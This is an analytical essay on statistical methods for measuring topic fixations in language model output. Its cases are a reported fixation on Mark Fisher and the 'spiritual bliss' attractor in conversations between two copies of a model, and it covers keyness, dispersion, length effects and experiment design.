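Suppose a target corpus and a baseline each contain 10,000 conversations and 10 million words of model text. The model under study mentions Fisher 60 times, and the comparison model mentions him 10 times. In one version, the 60 mentions come from three long conversations with 20 mentions each. In the other, they come from 55 conversations, five with two mentions and 50 with one. The ten baseline mentions come from eight conversations in both versions.

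| | Clustered | Spread out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mentions, target and baseline | 60 and 10 | 60 and 10 |
| G2 from mentions | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| Conversations with the name, target and baseline | 3 and 8 | 55 and 8 |
| Prevalence, target and baseline | 0.03% and 0.08% | 0.55% and 0.08% |
| G2 from conversations | 2.4 | 39.5 |

The ordinary G2 does not use the boundaries between conversations, so it is the same in both columns. It is also far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. If we count conversations instead of mentions, the apparent fixation disappears in the case with three conversations against eight, and the small remaining difference runs in the opposite direction. In the case with 55 against eight, the evidence for a fixation is as strong as before.

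The last row uses text-dispersion keyness, which Egbert and Biber proposed in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*. They proposed it because ordinary keyness treats a corpus as a single whole and so picks out words that are frequent but often not widespread. G2 is calculated in the usual way, but from the numbers of texts with and without the word in each corpus instead of the numbers of words.

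Some analysts prefer to keep the mention counts and change the test. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, recommends permutation tests, which work with almost any keyness score and require no assumption about how words are distributed within documents. In the Fisher example, the analyst would randomly split all 20,000 conversations into two groups of 10,000 and count the mentions in each. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst would check how often the two groups differ by at least 50 mentions, as the real corpora do.

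In the clustered version, about a quarter of the shuffles give a difference of at least 50 mentions between the two groups, because the three long conversations land in the same group that often and always produce such a difference when they do. A difference that arises by chance so often is no evidence of a fixation. In the spread-out version, fewer than one shuffle in ten million gives a difference that large.

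### Measuring how evenly a name is spread

Prevalence is the simplest measure of dispersion, but it ignores how often each text uses the word and how long the text is. Gries (2021) illustrates this in *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis* with an invented corpus of 31,000 words in ten parts. In one version, a word occurs twice in each of the three largest parts. In the other, it occurs in three of the smallest parts, four times in one and once in each of the other two. The word's prevalence is three parts out of ten in both versions, although the first distribution is clearly more even.

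His alternative, deviation of proportions (DP), compares where a word occurs with where it would occur if it were spread in proportion to the text. For each part of the corpus, let s be the part's share of all the words and v its share of the word's occurrences. Then:

DP = ½ × the sum, over all parts, of |v − s|

A DP of 0 means a perfectly even spread, and values near 1 mean that the occurrences are bunched into a small part of the corpus. The formula gives 0.52 for the first version of the ten-part corpus and 0.87 for the second. (Gries prints 0.81 for the second, which doesn't match his counts.)

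DP is less useful for a rare name in thousands of short conversations. Sixty mentions can reach at most 60 of the 10,000 conversations, so nearly all conversations must lack the name however evenly the model uses it. If the conversations were equally long, DP would be 0.9997 for the clustered version and 0.9945 for the spread-out one, and both look like extreme bunching. DP here is one minus the prevalence, and the prevalence is easier to read.

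DP becomes useful again with larger units. Suppose the target conversations come from 20 users who each contributed the same amount of text. DP is 0 if each user's conversations contain three of the 60 mentions, and 0.95 if one user's conversations contain all 60. Prevalence by conversation would not reveal this difference, because one enthusiast for cultural theory could account for all 55 conversations. An analyst who finds such a user should treat each user's whole history as one unit, both when counting and when shuffling.

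Prevalence still depends on text length, as Sönning (2023) points out in *Evaluation of keyness metrics*. Checking only the first 1,000 words the model writes in each conversation would make prevalence comparable between two models.

### One ranking or several numbers

Sönning compared 32 ways of scoring keywords on a task with a known answer. He divided a large collection of American academic writing and fiction into 100 pairs of small corpora. For each pair, every method ranked the same 700 verbs by how typical they were of academic writing. An established list of academic vocabulary contained 223 of these verbs. A perfect ranking would put all 223 in the top 223 places, while a random ranking would put about 32% of them there.

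| Method | Share of the 223 verbs in the top 223 (median) | Stability across the 100 corpora (maximum 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | 75% | 0.93 |
| Difference in prevalence | 75% | 0.92 |
| G2 from word counts | 48% | 0.81 |

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test ranks the texts of both corpora together by the word's rate in each text, from lowest to highest, and checks whether those from one corpus tend to rank higher. A text with 40 uses counts as one high-ranking text, so it can't dominate the result. In Sönning's example, each corpus has ten texts, and a word occurs 130 times in the target and 22 times in the baseline. G2 gives a probability below one in a quadrillion that chance would produce such a difference, while the rank-sum test gives 2.2%. Text-dispersion keyness gives 15.5%, because it compares only how many texts contain the word, eight of ten against five of ten, and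 ignores how much more heavily the target texts use it.

Egbert and Biber's measure also did considerably worse in the evaluation than the plain difference in prevalence, so the result supports counting texts more than it supports their formula. The result may not apply to chat logs, because the task covered only verbs, the academic texts averaged about 5,000 words, and dispersion had helped determine which verbs were on the established list. For a name as rare as Fisher's, the rank-sum test would also add little, since almost every conversation would tie at zero and the test would in effect compare prevalence.

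In *Not just frequency*, Gries (2025) objects to relying on any single number and proposes scoring each word separately for its frequency in the target, its association with the target, and how much more evenly it is spread there than in the baseline. Association means how far the word's split between the corpora departs from their relative sizes. In the invented Fisher example, the two versions have the same frequency and association scores and differ only in the third.

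Gries tried this on the academic part of the million-word Brown corpus of American English. The top 50 words by G2 included "staining" and "bronchial", which occurred 37 and 29 times, each in a single file. Ranking by association alone was no better, because thousands of words such as "brucellosis" occurred only in the academic texts and so shared a perfect score. Ranking by dispersion brought up "results", "method" and "therefore", which academics in any field might use.

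In his earlier paper, Gries multiplied the frequency of each of two words in spoken British English by a measure of how evenly it was spread. The results were almost the same, 375 for "pull" and 368 for "chairman", even though "chairman" was more than twice as frequent and much less evenly spread. Someone who saw only these merged scores would think the two words behaved alike.

A single ranking is still useful, because an analyst searching 50,000 words for unknown fixations has to read them in some order, and three separate scores do not supply one. A formula fixed in advance also gives the analyst less freedom to emphasise whichever score makes a favourite word look remarkable. Gries himself offers several ways to merge the scores, with weights that the researcher can set. Pojanapunya (2025), in *Comparing Frequency and Dispersion Keywords*, tested target corpora of 24, 100 and 200 texts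 and concluded that which score to use depends on what the researcher wants to find. The words that stood out by dispersion were more specific to the target corpus, while those that stood out by frequency were more common in both the target and reference corpora.

Ranking is hardly necessary for Fisher, because Anthropic has already named him. A report on one name can include the number of mentions, the prevalence in both corpora and the number of users.

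### A test of the Fisher claim

A proper test needs new conversations, and ordinary logs would be a poor source of them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for cybersecurity work, so few of their conversations will have been about philosophy. Anthropic would have to run the test itself or give researchers access to the model.

The sampling unit should be the conversation, and each conversation should start from a different prompt. A researcher could collect several thousand philosophy questions and ask each one once, followed by two or three fixed prompts such as "Go on". Fixed follow-ups matter because a human tester who recognised Fisher's name might ask about him. The outcome for each conversation is whether Fisher's name appears in the model's first 1,000 words.

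Asking 100 questions 30 times each would be easier but much less informative, because replies to the same question resemble one another. If the correlation between such replies were only 0.1, the 3,000 conversations would carry about as much information as 770 independent ones.

Researchers should divide the questions into groups beforehand. One group would cover subjects far from Fisher's, such as free will, the nature of numbers or the problem of induction. Another would cover capitalism, nostalgia and popular culture, where a well-read person might mention him. Only an excess of mentions in the first group would support the claim that the model brings him up when the subject gives little reason to, since frequent mentions in the second would show familiarity with the literature.

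If the researcher uses real conversations instead, they must exclude any in which Fisher came up before the model mentioned him, whether in a user message, the system prompt, an uploaded document or a search result. The rule should also cover indirect references, such as the title of one of his books. As with the creature words, the researcher should fix the rule in advance and apply it to both models. Someone should then read every match, because a discussion of induction may well mention R. A. Fisher, the statistician, and a search for the surname alone will count those mentions too.

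Opus 4.6 should be one comparison model, to show whether the habit is new. Another should come from a different company, in case several Claude models share the habit. All the models should answer the same questions. It would also help to count every other thinker they name. If Mythos Preview names three times as many thinkers as Opus 4.6 does, mentions of Fisher could triple even if he isn't a favourite.

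The number of conversations needed depends mostly on how rare the name is. The table gives the approximate number needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level.

| Prevalence in the model under study | Prevalence in the comparison model | Conversations needed from each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1% | 285 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 14,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

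The first three rows are all for a fivefold difference, and the number of conversations needed to detect it rises roughly in proportion to the rarity of the name. The last row is for a doubling, which takes about eight times as many conversations to detect as the fivefold difference in the second row. If Mythos Preview brings up Fisher in one out of 20 philosophy conversations, an afternoon of automated testing would confirm it. If it does so in only one out of 1,000, staff noticed it by luck, and a small study would probably find nothing.

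### Why Nagel is weaker evidence

The evidence for Nagel is weaker than its three sources make it look. Where Anthropic describes the context, the subject is conscious experience or the senses of an animal, and those subjects lead to Nagel anyway. It would be more unusual for a model to discuss what it is like to be an animal without mentioning him. He won the Berggruen Prize, a major philosophy award, in November 2026. *Thomas Nagel Did Not Deserve the Berggruen Prize* (Veit, 2026) quotes the press release, which credits his bat essay with informing discussions in philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and AI.

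Suppose other models mention Nagel in 30% of conversations about consciousness and Fisher in 0.1% of conversations about philosophy. A model with no special interest in either would mention Nagel in at least four of ten consciousness conversations 35% of the time. It would mention Fisher in at least two of ten philosophy conversations in only about one of every 22,000 sets of ten. Each conversation that mentions Fisher is therefore much stronger evidence of a special interest than one that mentions Nagel, provided that Fisher's real baseline rate is that low. Nobody has reported that rate.

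A model can also mention Nagel unusually often because it discusses consciousness unusually often. For example, if Mythos Preview turned to consciousness in 20% of open-ended philosophical conversations and another model did so in 5%, and both named Nagel in 30% of those, he would appear in 6% of the first model's conversations and 1.5% of the second's. This fourfold difference would reflect a fixation on consciousness rather than on Nagel.

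This explanation fits other results in the card. The tasks that Mythos Preview ranked highest included accounts of its own introspection, and Anthropic considers the model too drawn to uncertainty about its own experience. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare models only within conversations about consciousness, then look for Nagel in conversations where nobody has raised the subject. Nagel has also written on ethics, justice and equality, so conversations about those subjects would need the same check.

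The readings of internal activity have the same problem. They show that something associated with Nagel is active while the model discusses consciousness, as one would expect in any model trained on the literature. It would be more telling if Nagel's name appeared in the model's activity during a conversation about tax law, or if the signal during discussions of consciousness were much stronger than the same tool finds in Opus 4.6 during the same discussions.

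### What "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher" adds

The model wrote "I was hoping you'd ask" in reply to someone who had just asked about Fisher. The remark made the story memorable because it sounds as if the model had wanted the question beforehand, but a friendly human expert might also say it. González Senosiain (2026), in *Why was Claude Mythos thinking about Mark Fisher?*, compares it to the ritual weeping that the anthropologist Marcel Mauss studied in 1921. Mauss argued that such expressions could be both obligatory and sincere. By the same reasoning, the model's phrase could be conventional and still express something, though it doesn't show that anyone was waiting for the question.

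A simple experiment could test whether the phrase is specific to Fisher. The researcher would take conversations in which the model has mentioned several thinkers and ask it to elaborate on one of them, chosen at random. If the model says it was hoping for the question as often when asked about Immanuel Kant as when asked about Fisher, the phrase is a verbal tic unrelated to Fisher in particular. If it says so mostly about Fisher, the habit involves more than how readily the model produces his name. Conversations in which the user mentions Fisher first would show whether the remark depends on the model having brought him up.

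Even if the model made the remark only about Fisher, that would not show that it prefers him in any practical sense. Eleos AI Research, an independent organisation that studies the welfare of AI systems, interviewed two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview for the card. It found that the model readily talks as if it had experiences, with phrases such as "What I find most frustrating is", and that its stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predict the tasks it chooses. The model's statement that it hopes to discuss Fisher therefore needs support from its choices, such as whether it picks him when free to write about any of 20 thinkers.

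Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, since the explanation is also output with the same unknown causes. González Senosiain describes how the writer Isaac Marcet tried this with Claude Fable. Fable replied that it shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, and attributed the interest in Fisher to the training text and incentives. The explanation is plausible, but Fable was giving an opinion about another model's behaviour, since the habit belonged to Mythos Preview, which came before both Fable and Mythos 5.

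Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output, are a better way to look for the cause. Anthropic used them when the model kept expressing uncertainty about its own experience, and often traced this to examples written to shape the model's character. It could run the same analysis on the first sentence that names Fisher in each conversation. Finding essays by or about Fisher among the most influential examples would point to the original training text, while finding sample conversations in which an assistant recommends him would point to a later stage of training.

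## Claude talking to itself: recurring topics and the effect of length

A tester who asks Claude about Mark Fisher increases how often Claude mentions him. Researchers can remove this influence by connecting two copies of a model, so that each receives the other's replies as if a user had written them. If the copies have no task and nobody steers them, a recurring topic must come from the model, the opening instruction or the situation. These experiments have produced some of the most striking reports of fixations, but the fixations are hard to measure because the conversations are long and change as they go on.

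### The "spiritual bliss" finding

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described conversations between two copies of the model that began with instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to enter from many starting points and then stay in.

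Opus 4 also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations in automated safety tests that assigned it tasks or roles, including harmful ones. But when the two copies could end their conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically after discussing some philosophy and thanking each other but before any bliss. The full sequence therefore depended partly on the experimenter keeping the conversation going.

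### Word counts without a baseline

Anthropic supported the description with word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. These are some of the most frequent words it listed.

| Word | Average uses per conversation | Conversations that contain it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| every | 67.7 | 100% | 423 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
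| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| feel | 37.0 | 100% | 96 |

The card doesn't give the length of the conversations or the same counts for any other model. If the conversations averaged 10,000 words, "consciousness" made up about one word in 100, and if they averaged 50,000, about one in 520. Both rates are far higher than in ordinary prose, so the finding holds for this word without a formal baseline. The finding is less clear for "every", because 68 uses would be a lot in 10,000 words but unremarkable in 100,000.

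A baseline would probably move "dance" and "eternal" up the list and "every" and "feel" down. The best one would be another company's model given the same instructions, because some of the vocabulary comes from the situation. In Anthropic's examples, Opus 4 begins by remarking that it is connected to another AI model and asking what that is like. Two strangers who knew only that they were both astronauts would probably talk about space, but that wouldn't show that either had a fixation on it.

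An average can reveal little about how emoji use is spread across conversations. The spiral emoji averaged 15.0 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 in total, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them. The other 275 or so came from 32 conversations, and the remaining 167 had none.

### The rerun of April 2026

Anthropic repeated the experiment for the Claude Mythos Preview card, this time with several models. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns per model, using different phrasings of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The most common topic was the performative side of the exchange for Opus 4.6 (46%), the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%).

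The endings also changed across models. Conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in bliss 32% of the time, but Anthropic found no such endings in any model from the 4.5 generation onward. Most conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 (66%) and between copies of Opus 4.6 (57%) ended with the copies exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies stayed coherent but repeatedly discussed their inability to finish.

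Part of the fall in the share for consciousness may come from how the topics were categorised. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's most common topic as the model's uncertainty about its own experiences, which many readers would call a question about consciousness. The openings Anthropic prints for Opus 4 and Mythos Preview are also similar. Opus 4's is a question about what kind of consciousness or experience the other copy has, and Mythos Preview's is "What's your experience like right now?" If the two categories were merged, the share would still fall, but from 72% for Sonnet 4 to between 50% and 55% for Mythos Preview, rather than to below 5%.

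Counting only the dominant topic also lowers the figures. The 2025 card reported that 90–100% of Opus 4's conversations turned to consciousness or related questions at some point. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside reader's summary of the rerun, reports consciousness as the dominant topic in about 35% of the same model's conversations. The two experiments used different instructions, but a conversation that spends ten turns on consciousness and 20 on gratitude would count only in the first figure. To compare generations fairly, a researcher could ask someone who doesn't know which model wrote each conversation to label it with more than one topic where needed.

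### Has the bliss ending disappeared?

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on self-interactions, so the newer evidence comes from outside the company. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations for each model. They report that Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite settled into spiritual bliss, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

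Chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement over Sonnet 4.5, even though five conversations is a small sample. If a model's true rate of bliss endings were above about 1.5%, 200 conversations would be likely to include at least one. At or below that rate, five conversations would usually include none.

The instructions are a better explanation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told each copy that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent, with "complete freedom" to explore anything that "calls to you", and asked it to engage authentically. This is closer to the wording of 2025 than to that of April 2026. Zhang's *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* instead used the plain instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and two copies of Sonnet 4 argued over which of them was Claude. In one run, one copy gave in, played a human user and asked for advice on working from home. Zhang's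 runs were informal and took a weekend, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Sonnet 4 turns to the topic of consciousness whatever the setting.

The two studies also defined bliss differently. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge to place each conversation in one of six phases, and counted the last two as bliss. The judge recognised the final phase, "symbolic compression", by features such as clipped prose and repeated symbols. They acknowledge that a conversation fading out in farewells looks much the same, so they accepted this label only if the conversation had already spent some time in the later phases. Anthropic put exchanges of single emoji in a separate category, so the same conversation might count as bliss in one study and as an emoji ending in the other.

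### Longer texts contain more of everything

Suppose a model uses a word at random with probability p at each position. The chance that a text of n words contains it at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A word used once per 10,000 words would appear in 3% of 300-word replies, 11% of 1,200-word replies and 95% of 30,000-word conversations. Prevalence is therefore of little use for long conversations, where even moderately common words appear in nearly every text. In Anthropic's table, for example, "every" and "feel" both have a prevalence of 100%.

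An analyst who knows the lengths can work backwards from prevalence to a rate:

p ≈ −ln(1 − P) / n

The formula gives one use per 10,000 words for both the 11% and the 3%, so the nearly fourfold difference in prevalence disappears. The calculation assumes that uses are independent. If they cluster, as surnames do, fewer texts will contain the word than the formula predicts.

The emoji counts in the rerun have a similar problem. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 only 0.2. Anthropic doesn't report the conversations' word counts, so we can't convert these averages into rates per word. Length could explain some of the gap between Opus 4.1 and Mythos Preview but hardly all of it, because Opus 4.1's conversations would have to be 35 times as long. Both models had 30 turns, so if Mythos Preview averaged 150 words a turn, Opus 4.1 would have had to average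 about 5,300.

The formula also gives the share of conversations that would contain at least one emoji if each emoji were placed independently. For an average of m per conversation, that share is approximately 1 − e^(−m), which is 18% for Opus 4.5, or about 36 of 200 conversations, and practically 100% for the other two models. The spiral emoji shows that placement isn't independent. It averaged 15.0 per conversation for Opus 4, so it should have appeared in all of that model's conversations, but it appeared in only 16.5% of them. Opus 4.5's total of about 40 emoji could therefore have come from a single conversation. A median, or the share of conversations with any emoji, would show whether emoji use was widespread or limited to a few conversations.

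Dividing by words would also create a new problem. A message of 40 emoji contains no words, so a conversation that ends in such messages has a very high rate per word just because the later messages have no text. Emoji per turn is easier to interpret. If a turn means one message, the averages are about 44 emoji per turn for Opus 4.1, 1.2 per turn for Mythos Preview and one every 150 turns for Opus 4.5.

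### Remedies and what they lose

The simplest way to correct for length is to report a topic's rate per word, but this averages over the whole conversation even if the topic appeared only at the end. Another way is to cut each conversation into windows of, say, 500 words and report the share of windows that contain the topic. Long conversations supply more windows, so the analyst should average within each conversation before averaging across them. Windows also split discussions that cross a boundary, and the method excludes texts shorter than one window.

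Cutting all conversations to the same length makes prevalence comparable but may remove the behavior being studied. In the invented example below, both models mention cosmic unity only in the last ten of 30 messages, where it comes up once every 100 words. Model A writes 100 words per message and model B writes 400.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mentions per conversation | 10 | 40 |
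| Mentions per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of 500-word windows with a mention | 33% | 33% |
| Mentions in the first 2,000 words | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions in the first 3,000 words | 10 | 0 |
| Mentions per 1,000 words in messages 21–30 | 10 | 10 |

Raw counts make B look four times as likely as A to raise the topic. Cutting the conversations at 2,000 words removes the topic from both models' logs. Cutting them at 3,000 words makes it look as if only A raises it, because B reaches that length by its eighth message. The last row is the most informative because it shows when the topic appears as well as how often.

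The same thing could happen with real data. Lopez-Sola and colleagues limited replies to 400 tokens, about 300 English words, when they used Anthropic's own interface, and set no limit elsewhere. A model limited to 300 words per message needs 34 messages to produce 10,000 words, while one that writes 900 needs 12. An analysis that cut both conversations at 10,000 words would compare the middle of one with the opening of the other.

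Regression, which estimates the effect of several factors at once, avoids discarding text. The formula for P can be rearranged so that length becomes a separate term, with r for the rate per word:

ln(−ln(1 − P)) = ln(r) + ln(n)

Standard software can fit this equation with the model's identity as a factor in r to estimate how the models' rates differ at equal length. This works only if the models' reply lengths overlap. Otherwise, the result depends entirely on the equation being right. The topic can also affect length. A model that enters the bliss state writes shorter and shorter messages, so adjusting for length could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

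The number of turns can also affect the result. The figure "32% of conversations ended in bliss" applies to conversations of 30 turns, and it might be lower at ten turns and higher at 60. Researchers could instead record the turn at which each conversation first reaches that state and plot the share that has reached it by each turn. Medical researchers plot the time until a relapse this way, and the method can also handle conversations that stop early.

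### How conversations drift

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this kind of change in debates. They had two copies of a model argue for and against 20 controversial propositions in 20-turn debates. They converted every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average for each proposition so that the subject of the debate would not dominate. Conversations from different models began in a similar region of this space, but each model's conversations then moved towards a separate region. Selected debates that the researchers repeated with different random seeds ended in similar places, and so did conversations in which neither copy had a side to defend.

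Their separation score is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of the first model's own final messages. With model B as the nearest neighbour of model A, this is equivalent to:

score = (spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres) / spread of A

Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but their formula can't give a score below 1, and two models with identically distributed endings would score 2. The eight published scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four are below 2. The repeated runs are more convincing, as is a similar map that Lopez-Sola and colleagues made of their own conversations. On one of that map's two main dimensions, the model's identity explained 43% of the variation over whole conversations and 72% from turn 20 onward.

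The debates also support Anthropic's observation that Claude Haiku 4.5, in an open-ended setting, most often comments on the conversation itself. A judge model scored Haiku far higher than the other models for doing this. When Haiku debated a different model, the partner began to do it more as well. A habit that appears in a long conversation may therefore have come from the other participant, so an analyst who wants to know what a model does unprompted should look at early turns separately.

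### Why bliss?

The most common explanation is that a slight tendency grows as each copy of Claude responds to the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to asking an image generator to reproduce a picture hundreds of times. Each reproduction adds a tiny bias, until the bias dominates the picture. On this account, Anthropic trained Claude to be warm, curious and open-minded, which made it "kind of a hippie", with a tendency towards spiritual talk too mild to detect in an answer about flatworm genetics.

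As a simple example of how this could work, suppose that 1% of each message is spiritual talk that the model would produce anyway, and that the model also carries over some fraction of the previous message's share.

| Carry-over | First message | 30th message | 60th message | Final level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 1% | 23% | 35% | 50% |

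All three models look the same in a single reply, but they differ in how strongly they echo what came before. A modest change in training could move a model from the last row to the first. That would explain how a state so common in Opus 4 could disappear within a few versions, but nobody has measured Claude's carry-over.

In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish find amplification broadly convincing as an explanation. Bowman says that copies given another subject will discuss it until they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, then drift into bliss. Fish is surprised that this tendency nearly always dominates, since Claude has many others. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objects that a tendency that feeds on itself should keep growing, yet the conversations go from manic joy to calm and then to near silence.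 Ko and Geiping's debates give another reason for caution, because the copies did not consistently push each other towards more extreme opinions.

*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum post that compares several explanations, suggests that each turn might make the conversation simpler, more self-referential, more confident or harder to contradict, rather than more spiritual. "Everything is one" is simple and difficult to dispute, and silence is simpler still, so this explanation fits the quiet endings better. A researcher could test it by counting hedges, disagreements and words in each turn.

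A second explanation is that models imitate what they have read about AI. Training only partly defines an assistant's character, and the model may fill the gaps with science fiction and other writing about how AI behaves. Bowman thinks that what models learn about language models increasingly influences how they act. Opus 4 can't have read Anthropic's report on itself, though people had already posted similar conversations with earlier Claude models. Newer models from other companies may well have read the report, so the bliss that Lopez-Sola and colleagues found in Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen could be partly imitation. But when Bowman wrote prompts meant to reproduce a darker, prophetic style of AI conversation already circulating online, they produced almost none of it, which is some evidence against this explanation. A proper test would compare two versions of a model, one trained with text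 about AI conversations and one without.

The explanations so far assume that the model is still behaving as an assistant. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a LessWrong post about self-conversations across many models, its author guesses that long, strange conversations weaken the effects of the assistant's training and leave behaviour closer to a base model's. The evidence is that OLMo versions from early in fine-tuning tended to repeat themselves, while later ones were more coherent. This weakening might explain loops and repeated symbols, but not why Claude's loops were about gratitude and unity.

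### Could it be a real interest?

The main evidence that Claude is drawn to the subject is what it says. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 transcripts of the conversations, it expressed wonder and described them as positive, joyous states, if it has experiences at all. But *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, in a reply to a commenter, distinguishes approving of a state after reading about it from steering towards it. Opus 4 would probably describe many other pleasant conversations in the same way.

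Claude's choices fit poorly with the idea that its free conversations follow its preferences. Copies that could leave a conversation typically did so before reaching bliss. In Anthropic's test of task preferences, Opus 4 ranked writing a guide to building a cheap water filter among its favourites. If its free conversations followed those preferences, we would expect at least some to be about water filters, but they turned to cosmic unity.

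Such a conversation also partly shapes the opinions models express late in it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave six models a questionnaire with and without a finished conversation in their context. With the conversation, the models were more likely to endorse the view that nature is conscious and less likely to favour mechanistic explanations. Some of this happens without a partner. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families regularly claimed to have experiences when prompts directed a single copy's attention to its own processing.

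Other models end up on different topics. Copies of GPT-5.2, for example, tend to start designing and building things. A series of small local tendencies could lead there without any lasting preference for engineering. One commenter on the LessWrong post compares this to a person who finishes a bowl of crisps while already full. A better test of interest would interrupt the conversation at different points, offer the model a choice of subjects, and see whether it returned to the old one.

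Anthropic says that the favourite topics and emoji reveal distinct "personalities", but is unsure whether these are personalities in a meaningful sense or "trained stylistic tendencies". It also notes that the conversations become aimless. Some begin with a small task or question that the copies invent, but they lose this structure within a few turns. At least one habit also appears outside the experiment. Mythos Preview's copies spend their last turns trying to say goodbye, and the model similarly tends to wind down conversations with people sooner than they expect, even on subjects that seem to engage it. An analyst could look for this habit in ordinary logs by counting how often the model writes a closing remark before the user shows any sign of leaving.

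## Models given almost no prompt: topics, and whether they show preferences

When two copies of a model talk to each other, there is no user, but each copy still influences what the other talks about. Researchers can remove that influence by giving a single model a few words that name no subject and letting it continue, so that it has to supply the topic. To interpret the results, they need a consistent way to name the topics and separate evidence on whether the model would choose a recurring topic over another.

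### Thirty-six openings and 256,000 texts

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) ran this experiment on 16 open models from four families. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to about 3,000 words, each beginning with one of 36 openings picked at random. The openings came in six styles, including conversational fillers ("Actually,"), invitations to reason ("Let's break this down."), the first words of academic abstracts ("This article presents") and single punctuation marks.

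| Family | Models | Characteristic topics | Programming and mathematics combined |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) | 51.7% |
| Qwen | 7 | multiple-choice exam questions | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | religion (4.6%) | 19.9% |
| Llama | 5 | literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) | lowest of the four |

Religion made up 2.6% of Qwen's texts, 1.9% of Llama's and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Religion is characteristic of DeepSeek only in comparison with the other families, since programming and mathematics were among the five most common topics in every family.

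The openings name no subject, but some suggest one. "Let's think step by step" is often used to prompt models to solve mathematics problems, and "The authors argue that" belongs in a research paper. The academic openings produced more medicine and biology, while the fillers, the invitations to reason and the punctuation marks mostly led to mathematics and programming. Kwon and Zou split the openings in half in ten different ways and found similar topics each time. However, every half contained three openings of each style, so this check shows that the choice of opening within a style matters little. A set with more academic openings would probably have produced more medicine.

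### From texts to topic labels

Models that continue raw text sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, so Kwon and Zou first cut off each affected output where the repetition began. This applied to the 6.8% of outputs with a phrase of at least ten characters that repeated five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, whose repeated phrases averaged 250 characters. A phrase of that length that fills the last 6,000 characters of a text appears 24 times, which would badly distort a word count. Repetition has less effect on counts of topic labels because each text is counted once.

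A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then generated its own broad category and narrower subcategory for each text. Kwon and Zou had first tried keyword-extraction software, but it did not work on proofs and program code. They also labelled about 100 texts by hand and found this slow and unreliable because the topics varied widely.

Labels can group texts that share a subject but few words. One DeepSeek text cites verses from John, Matthew and Hebrews, and another might discuss prayer or the lives of saints. A keyness list would spread this shared subject over dozens of words, each with a modest score, and a search for "religion" might find none of the texts.

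Word counts can suggest that a model's outputs are more varied when their meanings are more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared sets of 16 stories that versions of the open model Olmo 3 wrote for the same prompt. One tuned model scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23) but lower for differences in meaning (0.20 against 0.54).

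Giving each text a single category also loses detail. An explanation of a software bug that compares it to a goblin counts as programming, and an essay on Mark Fisher counts as philosophy, as does every essay on Kant. A subcategory might name Fisher, but only if he was the main subject. Labeling therefore works well for finding broad subjects but often misses the habits of wording and name-dropping that users notice first.

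The breadth of the categories also affects which model family looks most specialised. Literature, psychology and philosophy together make up 23.4% of Llama's texts, almost as much as mathematics in GPT-OSS. If these were combined into a single "humanities" category, Llama would seem to have a strong favourite too.

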